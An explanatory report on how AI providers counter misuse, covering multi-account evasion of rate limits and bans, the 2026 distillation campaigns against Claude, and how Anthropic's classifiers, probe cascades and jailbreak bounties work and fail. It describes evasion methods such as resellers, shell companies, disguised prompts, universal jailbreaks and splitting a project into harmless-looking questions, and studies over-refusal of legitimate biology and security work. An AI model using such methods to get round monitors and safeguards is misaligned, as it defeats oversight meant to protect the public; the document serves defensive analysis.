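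### Limits that respond to the customer

A provider needn't give everyone the same cap. Anthropic automatically raises a new customer's limits as the customer builds up a history, and verified accounts on Ultra, one of its subscription plans, have no five-hour limit at all. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to limit what each of their users can do and to manually review those who exceed the limits. It also suggests that they consider offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to customers they trust. This advice matters because OpenAI sets limits for organisations and projects, so one spammer using a large app can send many requests without reaching the cap.

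Rate limits that vary with trust are better than uniform ones because they slow down new customers but not established ones. How well they work depends on how accurately the provider judges trust. A record of paid bills shows that a customer can pay, but an organised group can pay for months before doing anything suspicious.

A provider could also tighten an account's limit after blocked requests. Suppose it sharply slows any account that has 20 requests blocked in a month. An attacker whose attempts succeed one time in a thousand would get about 20 tries at full speed, with a 2 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent over a thousand tries. A business that sends 100,000 harmless requests a month, of which the classifier wrongly blocks one in 10,000, would have only ten blocked, too few to trigger the slowdown. This is a strong argument for such a rule, at least for customers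 whose work looks nothing like misuse.

It works less well for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of a security researcher's requests, she will reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 requests, which an automated tool can send in an afternoon. The provider would then need staff to verify her or review her case. The rule also can't count attempts that the safeguards fail to recognise, so someone whose first request succeeds never triggers it. An attacker who does trigger it can open a new account, where the count restarts at zero.

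## When one user holds many accounts

Providers attach rate limits, bans and records of past behaviour to accounts, but the people and organisations that cause harm can each hold more than one. If an account that starts with a full token bucket can send B + rT requests in T minutes, someone with k such accounts can send

k(B + rT)

With a hundred accounts, a cap of 50 requests a minute allows 55,000 requests in the first ten minutes instead of 550.

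A ban costs its target only the price of a new account, which the attacker in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada opened after OpenAI banned a first one. Call that price c, and suppose an account lasts for m exchanges before the provider closes it. Bans then add

c / m

to the cost of each exchange. If a new account costs $1 and lasts for 1,000 exchanges, that is a tenth of a cent. The provider can raise the figure by making accounts harder to get or by closing them sooner.

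An account's history is also less useful when its owner has other accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting the model to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. If it had spread the tests evenly over 1,000 accounts, each would have sent about 12, so a rule that slows any account with 20 blocked requests would never have applied.

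A single account can also serve many people, so its history doesn't describe any one of them. Anthropic investigated a reseller's account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

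The largest publicly reported cases involve distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the three companies used resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether these accounts are among the 24,000.

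The 16 million exchanges come to about 667 per account. Under a cap of 50 requests a minute, an account with a full bucket could send 667 requests in just over 12 minutes, while a single account would need about 222 days to send all 16 million.

Speed was probably only one reason for using so many accounts. By November 2026, Anthropic's Start tier allowed 4,000 requests a minute, so one account could send 16 million in under three days if the limits on text and spending didn't stop it first. But that account would be extremely conspicuous. Spreading the requests over thousands of accounts can make each one's use look ordinary, and losing a few makes little difference.

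Accounts varied widely around this average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume, their repetitive structure and their focus on a few valuable abilities, such as coding and using software tools. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, for example, looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also synchronised their requests and shared payment methods.

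Anthropic compared network addresses, technical data attached to requests, and reports from other companies to work out who was responsible. It says some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

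The practice continued after the publicity. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports on a June letter in which Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba. In September, Anthropic described further operations by seven Chinese companies. The figures below are Anthropic's, except those in the last column, which are calculated as if each company divided its requests evenly among its accounts.

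| Company and period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |

A cap of 50 requests a minute allows 72,000 a day, more than 80 times the highest figure in that column.

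Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because the companies used the same resellers.

The 300,000 Moonshot requests came from Moonshot's own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed them to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Requests like these are hard to tell from ordinary use because ordinary people wrote them. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic can't prevent this by closing a company's accounts, because the company doesn't need an account to buy the records.

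### How much of this others confirm

Anthropic has an interest in how people understand these events. It competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow Chinese AI, and Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for controls on advanced chips.

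None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published its article on the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry.

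Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but it objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. Fortune (2026) placed the February case in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. In a related dispute, music publishers are suing Anthropic, alleging that it copied song lyrics to train Claude. Anthropic defends this as fair use.

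The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and others of disguised distillation, in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, jointly published a warning about this practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and two other companies, and said they had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

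The advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1's release.

Chinese companies therefore probably distilled American models on a large scale through disguised accounts, though none of the accusers is neutral. The evidence for Anthropic's exact counts is weaker. "Millions of requests" is consistent with 16 million but doesn't confirm it, and the agencies may have relied partly on information from the companies.

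### Software that repackages free access

Pooling accounts doesn't require the resources of a large company. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies free software that turns the access a company offers through its website or app into an API for other programs. Strangers can then use a customer-service chatbot, for example, to write code at the company's expense.

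The researchers examined 100 projects by hand, and 76 met their definition. They then ran 24 searches on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found 5,181 distinct projects. Automated tools, including an OpenAI model, narrowed these to 510, which the researchers checked by hand. After adding the first group and removing duplicates, they had 513 projects with 1,588 access paths (routes in the code from a user's request to a company's model) to 64 services. Ninety-three per cent of the projects date from 2026.

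The software could choose or rotate between accounts on 304 paths, or 19.1 per cent, so an operator with several free accounts could use all their allowances. The website of DeepSeek, a company itself accused of exploiting other people's models, was the most popular of the four leading web services, with 105 projects repackaging it.

The researchers found terms for 62 of these services, and 58 explicitly banned at least one relevant practice, such as automated access, account sharing or reselling. Only 35 placed even conditional restrictions on using several accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances.

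The study measures public code on GitHub, where a project may have thousands of users or none. Half the projects had at most one star (GitHub's version of a bookmark), while ten had 89 per cent of the stars. The researchers followed 199 projects for three months after the month each was created, and 110 had no further code changes.

The count also misses private software and projects on other sites. Two of 100 randomly chosen projects that the screening had rejected belonged in the study. If the same share holds for the roughly 4,500 rejected projects, the screening missed about 90, though a sample of 100 is too small for a precise estimate.

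Hou and colleagues also cite an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4 per cent of customer sign-ups at AI companies. Stripe sells tools against payment fraud, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

### Stolen accounts

An attacker can steal access to an account instead of opening one. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victims pay. During several break-ins, they found their victims' keys for AI services. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which he broke into.

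A stolen key gives the thief the benefit of the victim's payment record, higher limits and any identity checks the victim has passed. This undermines a policy of trusting established customers more, because that trust makes their accounts more valuable to steal. The victim may also have to pay for the thief's requests and then lose the account because of them.

Asking the account holder for a passport at sign-up doesn't prevent this kind of misuse. The provider has to notice a change in how the account is used, or the victim has to notice the theft and cancel the key.

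### What the remedies cost, and whom they exclude

Most remedies are meant to raise c, the price of an account, or to limit k, the number of accounts one user can hold. They also burden people who only want one account.

| Remedy | What it makes more expensive | Whom it may exclude | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment or phone check | Each new account, slightly | People without a bank card or their own phone number | Links conversations to a bank or phone record |
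| Identity document | Each new account, more so if each document works only once | People without accepted papers or with good reason to stay anonymous | Links conversations to a legal name |
| Verified organisation | Posing as a business | Freelancers and informal groups | Small for staff, unless the organisation must name its users |
| Trusted-access programme | Reaching the riskiest abilities | Independent researchers and small laboratories | Applicants must reveal what they are working on |
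| Sharing of indicators between companies | Moving to another provider after a ban | Anyone wrongly flagged, from several services at once | Passes information about users to competitors |

Payment checks make accounts more expensive and help providers link them. Shared payment methods were one sign that DeepSeek's accounts belonged together. But operators adapt, and Alibaba's first pool of accounts used throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards.

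The price of an account would have to rise a lot to deter such a company. If the price rose from a hypothetical $1 to $50, the cost of 24,000 accounts would rise from $24,000 to $1.2 million. Even that might be worth paying, since DeepSeek has put the cost of training one of its models at $5.6 million, a figure the US agencies call misleadingly low. A $50 price could be more of an obstacle to a fraudster who has to replace his account every week.

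Identity documents can limit k directly, if the provider accepts each person only once. They can also show facts that a phone number can't, such as nationality, which Anthropic was unable to verify in June 2026. Anthropic can require identity checks when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from unsupported countries, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only these accounts is much less intrusive than checking everyone, but an honest customer who triggers a check must still hand over documents or lose the service.

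A company can still use its employees' identities, or buy other people's. The US agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. In another case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that provided Claude to researchers in unsupported countries, including some who worked on making a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

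Checks on organisations have a similar weakness. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. A check of registration papers alone would probably pass such a firm, so the provider would also have to find out who owns it and who its customers are.

Trusted-access programmes give approved users abilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. Anthropic's September report makes a good argument for them in biology. It describes two researchers who used Claude to study toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The company designed its classifier to target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it let most of this work through. Because a provider often can't infer intent from such technical text, Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to trusted users.

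But people also exploit special programmes. In February, Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its schemes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three. Sometimes the concern is a genuine institution. One of the grant applications that Anthropic's classifier blocked was for work at a military research institute, and verifying the applicant's employer would have confirmed that concern without resolving it.

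Sharing indicators, such as the network addresses behind a fraudulent pool, makes it harder for a banned user to move elsewhere. Sharing should work especially well against resellers that serve several companies through the same accounts. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic says antitrust rules make sharing harder and has asked Congress to help.

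The antitrust concern is reasonable because these companies compete with some of the customers they might blacklist. If one of the three wrongly accused a small AI company, that company might lose access to all of them.

The agencies suggest another response, which doesn't require knowing who the user is. A provider can send suspected distillers subtly altered answers or route them to a weaker model without telling them. The operator may then not realize that he needs a new account, as he would after a ban. But a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers, and he could hardly appeal a penalty he didn't know about.

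### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do the same for foreign customers who rent computing power, but the proposal would not have covered people who only send requests to someone else's model. For hosted models, the September advisory recommends, but does not require, stronger identity verification and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a whole business, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

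The main argument for making such checks compulsory is that a provider that asks for a passport will lose customers to one that asks only for an email address. The people the checks are meant to keep out will be among the first to leave. A rule that applies to every provider removes this competitive disadvantage, at least within one country.

The strongest objection to identity checks is privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their governments, and many would ask less if the provider held their legal name. A dissident may have good reason not to trust any company with both their name and their questions. A provider that collects millions of identity documents also becomes a target for thieves. Compliance costs would burden small providers more than Google, and determined groups could still use shell companies, borrowed identities and stolen keys. The checks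 also wouldn't apply to people who run models with published weights themselves.

Checking only customers who send a lot of requests spares casual users, but a customer can easily avoid the check by splitting the work across accounts. A threshold of 1,000 requests a day per account would have missed every operation in the table above, assuming each operation split its requests evenly. Requiring identification for particularly dangerous abilities makes more sense, provided the provider can classify them, because every extra account then has to pass the same check. That does little against distillation of ordinary skills such as coding, which providers want to sell to everyone.

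Governments could instead punish the organisations behind the accounts. Anthropic has asked Congress to penalise Chinese companies that distil American models, and points out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Lawfare considers direct action against specific companies a more promising deterrent, but notes that it is constrained by the wider trade relationship between the US and China. Reuters reported in mid-June that the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration did not go through with it.

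Safeguards that act on the content of requests don't depend on identifying the sender. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to a model from another American company, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

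## Classifiers that judge single exchanges

Two papers by researchers at Anthropic describe how the company builds its classifiers and how they performed in its own tests.

### From a list of rules to a block

Building such a classifier begins with a written list of what it should block and what it should allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call this list a constitution. Their example for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, and allows questions about common medicines, household products and school chemistry. Anthropic's post introducing the method, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the simpler example of allowing a recipe for mustard but blocking one for mustard gas. The researchers consider the list of permitted topics essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking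 too much harmless chemistry.

The list is too short to train a classifier, so the researchers use a language model to turn it into a large set of examples. The model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, writes both requests and answers on each topic. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless requests written by contractors. When a new danger comes up, the company can edit the list and produce a new training set without waiting for people to try the new misuse.

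The classifier is a language model trained on these examples to give each text a score. The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Scoring the answer is harder because users receive the text while the model is still writing it. After each token, the classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. But in a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 of the answers that the system cut off had already revealed harmful information.

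Sharma and colleagues chose their classifiers' thresholds by first limiting false positives and then looking for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. How many harmful requests get through therefore depends partly on how much the company is willing to annoy customers with false positives.

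When a request scores above the threshold, the developer can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with many flagged requests to Fable. A false positive then does less harm, because the customer still gets an answer. This makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. If the weaker model can also help cause the harm, it needs its own safeguards.

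### The first version and its tests

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that works across a class of harmful requests. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions.

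However, this version refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat website, which made it useless as a product. The researchers built an improved version with new rules that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

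The 3,000 hours of human attacks and the low refusal rate therefore belong to different systems.

The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each layer of the early version contributed. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safeguards, a low figure because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. The model's trained refusals lowered the success rate to 14 per cent, adding the request classifier lowered it to 2 per cent, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The answer classifier therefore missed a quarter of the attacks that had got past the other two layers. This miss rate is one of the conditional terms in the formula for defence in depth.

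Willison (2025), who blogs about software, was disappointed that the contest's goal was a single jailbreak for all ten questions, because a method that works on only some of them would also reveal a worrying gap. The researchers' reason is that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model. A novice completes each step with a probability of 95 per cent if he gets a fully detailed answer, and 50 per cent if he gets half the detail. Going by their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60 per cent of the time and half the detail otherwise. His average chance per step is then

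0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a process with ten steps, the classifiers cut his chance of finishing from about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) to about 7 per cent (0.77¹⁰). For a single step, they cut it only from 95 to 77 per cent. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for harms that need just one good answer, such as a piece of malware. The researchers acknowledge that someone who fails at a step can ask again, so the model probably overstates the protection for long projects too.

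In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that this test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. However, a real attacker can take more than a week.

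### A cheap check before an expensive one

Nearly all exchanges are harmless, so running a capable classifier on every one wastes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the waste with a cascade. A check that uses little computation screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first check can flag many harmless exchanges without bothering customers, because it never blocks anything by itself.

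If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + f × c₂

In the researchers' first cascade, the initial check used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed on about 10 per cent of exchanges. The cascade therefore used about 43 per cent (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange, and most of that went to the initial check.

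The final version replaces the first-stage check with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes internally while it reads and writes. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second-stage classifier, so the average computation per exchange falls to about 5.5 per cent of what that classifier uses on one exchange. That is about an eighth of the first cascade's computation and agrees with the reduction the researchers report.

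For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

A score z corresponds to a probability of harm of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of zero means an even chance. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 (88 per cent) and the classifier gives it −3 (5 per cent). The combined score is −0.25 (44 per cent), so a system with a threshold of 50 per cent would let the exchange through despite the probe's high score.

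In a cascade, the more compute-intensive classifier can't block anything the first check fails to pass on. But combining the two has a benefit besides saving compute. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This supports the idea that layers of the same type tend to miss the same attacks, and that mixing types of check helps.

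The new system also scores the request and the answer together, because an answer may look harmless until it is read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cascade. Its first stage checks only the topic, for example whether a text is about biology.

The researchers had people attack four designs in turn. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

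| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. Its 3.5 per cent overhead is a share of the compute that the older classifiers added to the model's own. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds roughly 1 per cent to the model's compute.

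Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The improvement appears smaller in the table, where the researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic, so the drop to 0.050 per cent is about a third. The two designs in between refused less than the final one.

The improvement in security is also less certain than the table suggests. If the final design were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Assuming each discovery is an independent random event, the chance of finding one or none would still be 12 per cent. The researchers also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the two cascades.

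No participant found a universal jailbreak for either cascade. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found some for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders carried out the attacks in all these tests, but the company that sells the model chose the questions, the rewards and the grading.

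### Why most blocks can be mistakes

The effect of a 0.05 per cent false positive rate depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, one in 100,000 is harmful, and its classifiers block 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. They would block 95 harmful exchanges a day and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
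|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful exchanges | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless exchanges | About 5,000 | About 9,994,900 |

Of the 5,095 blocks a day, 95 are correct, which is less than 2 per cent. In general, if a share h of exchanges is harmful and the classifiers catch a share c of those and block a share w of the rest, the proportion of correct blocks is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)w)

The 10 million exchanges and the one in 100,000 are invented, since providers rarely publish such numbers. The two percentages come from different systems. The 95 per cent is from the automated test of 2025, in which every request was a jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons. The 0.05 per cent is the refusal rate of the final 2026 design on a month of real traffic. It includes correct refusals, but if harmful exchanges are this rare, nearly all the refusals must be mistakes.

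The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. Even if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, ten times the original rate, only about 16 per cent of blocks would be correct. To make half of all blocks correct at the original rate, the provider would have to cut wrong blocks from 5,000 a day to 95 without missing any more harmful requests.

The classifier may still be set well, even with about 53 wrong blocks for every correct one. If the correct block keeps somebody from getting help with a biological weapon, it seems worth giving 53 other people a slightly worse answer from a weaker model. It probably wouldn't be worth it for spam. A provider that uses the same threshold for every harm will be too strict about some and too lenient about others.

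A single block is therefore weak evidence against the user. If the provider in this example closed every blocked account, and each block fell on a different person, about 98 per cent of the people who lost their accounts would be innocent.

The mistakes are also spread unevenly across subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If 1 per cent of the 10 million exchanges were about chemistry and all 5,000 wrong blocks fell on them, 5 per cent of chemistry requests would be wrongly blocked, a hundred times the average rate.

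### The same words from a defender and an attacker

A classifier that understood every text perfectly would still make some errors, because people with different intentions can send identical requests. A programmer might paste in code they wrote and ask the model to find its security flaws so they can repair them, while a criminal who copied the code might send the same request to break into the company that uses it. The model's answer would be equally useful to both, which security specialists call dual use.

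A classifier has to give identical texts the same score. At best, it can estimate what share of the people who send a given text mean harm. If one in a thousand does, the provider can either help all thousand or refuse them all. More context sometimes helps, but a criminal can write "this is my own code" as easily as a legitimate programmer can. More training on the same text couldn't separate the two, but the provider could do so with better information about the sender, such as a verified employer.

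Useful research in biology can also involve dangerous organisms or substances. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure collapse.

What to block is therefore partly a policy decision, and Anthropic has changed its policy. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the company classed requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, and its classifiers blocked them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the later model may look for vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. The company says that it now blocks 60 per cent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, partly because it now allows these searches. The change also helps criminals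 who only want a list of flaws.

### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic decides which cybersecurity requests to block. Anthropic sorts requests by how dangerous they look, from clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits, through ambiguous ones to harmless ones. It deliberately sets the threshold past the point where harmless requests begin, so that the classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin.

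The margin gives the classifier room for error, and it also absorbs weak jailbreaks. As a simplified model, suppose that every request has a danger d, that disguising it lowers the score the classifier gives it by j, and that the classifier blocks whatever scores above t. A request gets through if

d − j ≤ t

If serious harm begins at danger H, a jailbreak has to lower the score by at least H − t to reach it, where H − t is the width of the margin (including the ambiguous band). A weaker jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the margin. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this weaker kind. In this model, a universal jailbreak lowers the score by a large j for every request in a class, and no margin of reasonable width would stop it.

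Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argued that the classifiers needed more work and that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months, though it also had a commercial reason not to wait. People who never ask about biology or security got the model sooner as a result, but those who do had requests blocked.

Harmless requests were affected most in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable with almost all requests blocked. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork often went to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this reduced the number of biology requests handed over by about 85 per cent, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If those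 results are accurate, most of the requests it previously handed over must have been harmless. Fable still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

CSO, a trade publication, reports similar trouble in security work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found in his first tests that Fable sent routine defensive work, including responding to break-ins and basic forensics, to the weaker model. That is one expert's early experience, but it fits Anthropic's description of the margin. The classifier Anthropic added after the government forced it to suspend Fable in June also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

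Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. But an average over all users is a poor guide to how often the safeguards affect a biologist, who may run into them every day. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent in the 2026 paper, because one session can contain dozens of requests and Fable's classifiers cover far more topics.

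Anthropic also announced a restriction on Fable that would be invisible to users, as Willison (2026) noted.

Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The company says that Fable 5.1's safeguards nevertheless produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. If more capable models keep needing wider margins, classifiers will have to become more accurate just to keep the burden on legitimate users constant.

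### Why filters stay imperfect

People can evade filters by disguising a harmful request, or the answer to it, so that the classifier scores it as harmless. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against this.

A classifier learns from examples, and nobody can write an example of every way to disguise a harmful request. Attackers can also choose their prompts after the company has finished training the classifier. Testing that finds no jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers described attacks of this general kind more than ten years before Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in public use.

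A stricter filter doesn't solve the problem either. The version that refused 44 per cent of traffic still let through substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions in nine reports. Mistakes in the surrounding software can also make a good classifier fail. During the same test, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Participants in the public test of 2025 found a universal jailbreak within a week, which supports the company's claim that robustness is impossible. Making that claim also prepares the public to forgive the company's next failure.

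### Whom a costly jailbreak keeps out

Anthropic responds that an imperfect filter still protects people if it makes jailbreaking difficult. When it launched Fable, Anthropic said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale.

Judging single exchanges works well against one-off users. An outside partner of Anthropic's sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Someone who copies a technique from a forum and gives up when it fails will probably get nothing. Because the partner tried only one request at a time, the result is weaker evidence about people who keep trying.

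Classifiers are a real but limited obstacle to a persistent individual. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the final design of 2026 reported that it took 30 hours. That is less than a working week for a skilled person, though a novice might need much longer or never succeed.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, with and without two of the disguises that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and 32 per cent with the other. A novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong. The researchers warn that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, and the difference between these two suggests the same.

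Cost alone is a weak defence against an organised group. At $100 an hour, 30 hours of expert work costs $3,000, which a state agency or a successful criminal business can easily afford. The group can then use the jailbreak on as many requests as it likes, and if it publishes the method, others can use it at no cost. Protection then depends on how quickly the provider discovers the jailbreak and retrains its classifier. Anthropic needed about two weeks in June to train one that, by its own figures, blocked a reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. A group may not need a jailbreak at all if it can divide its project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have nothing to block.

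## Finding misuse in a pattern of requests

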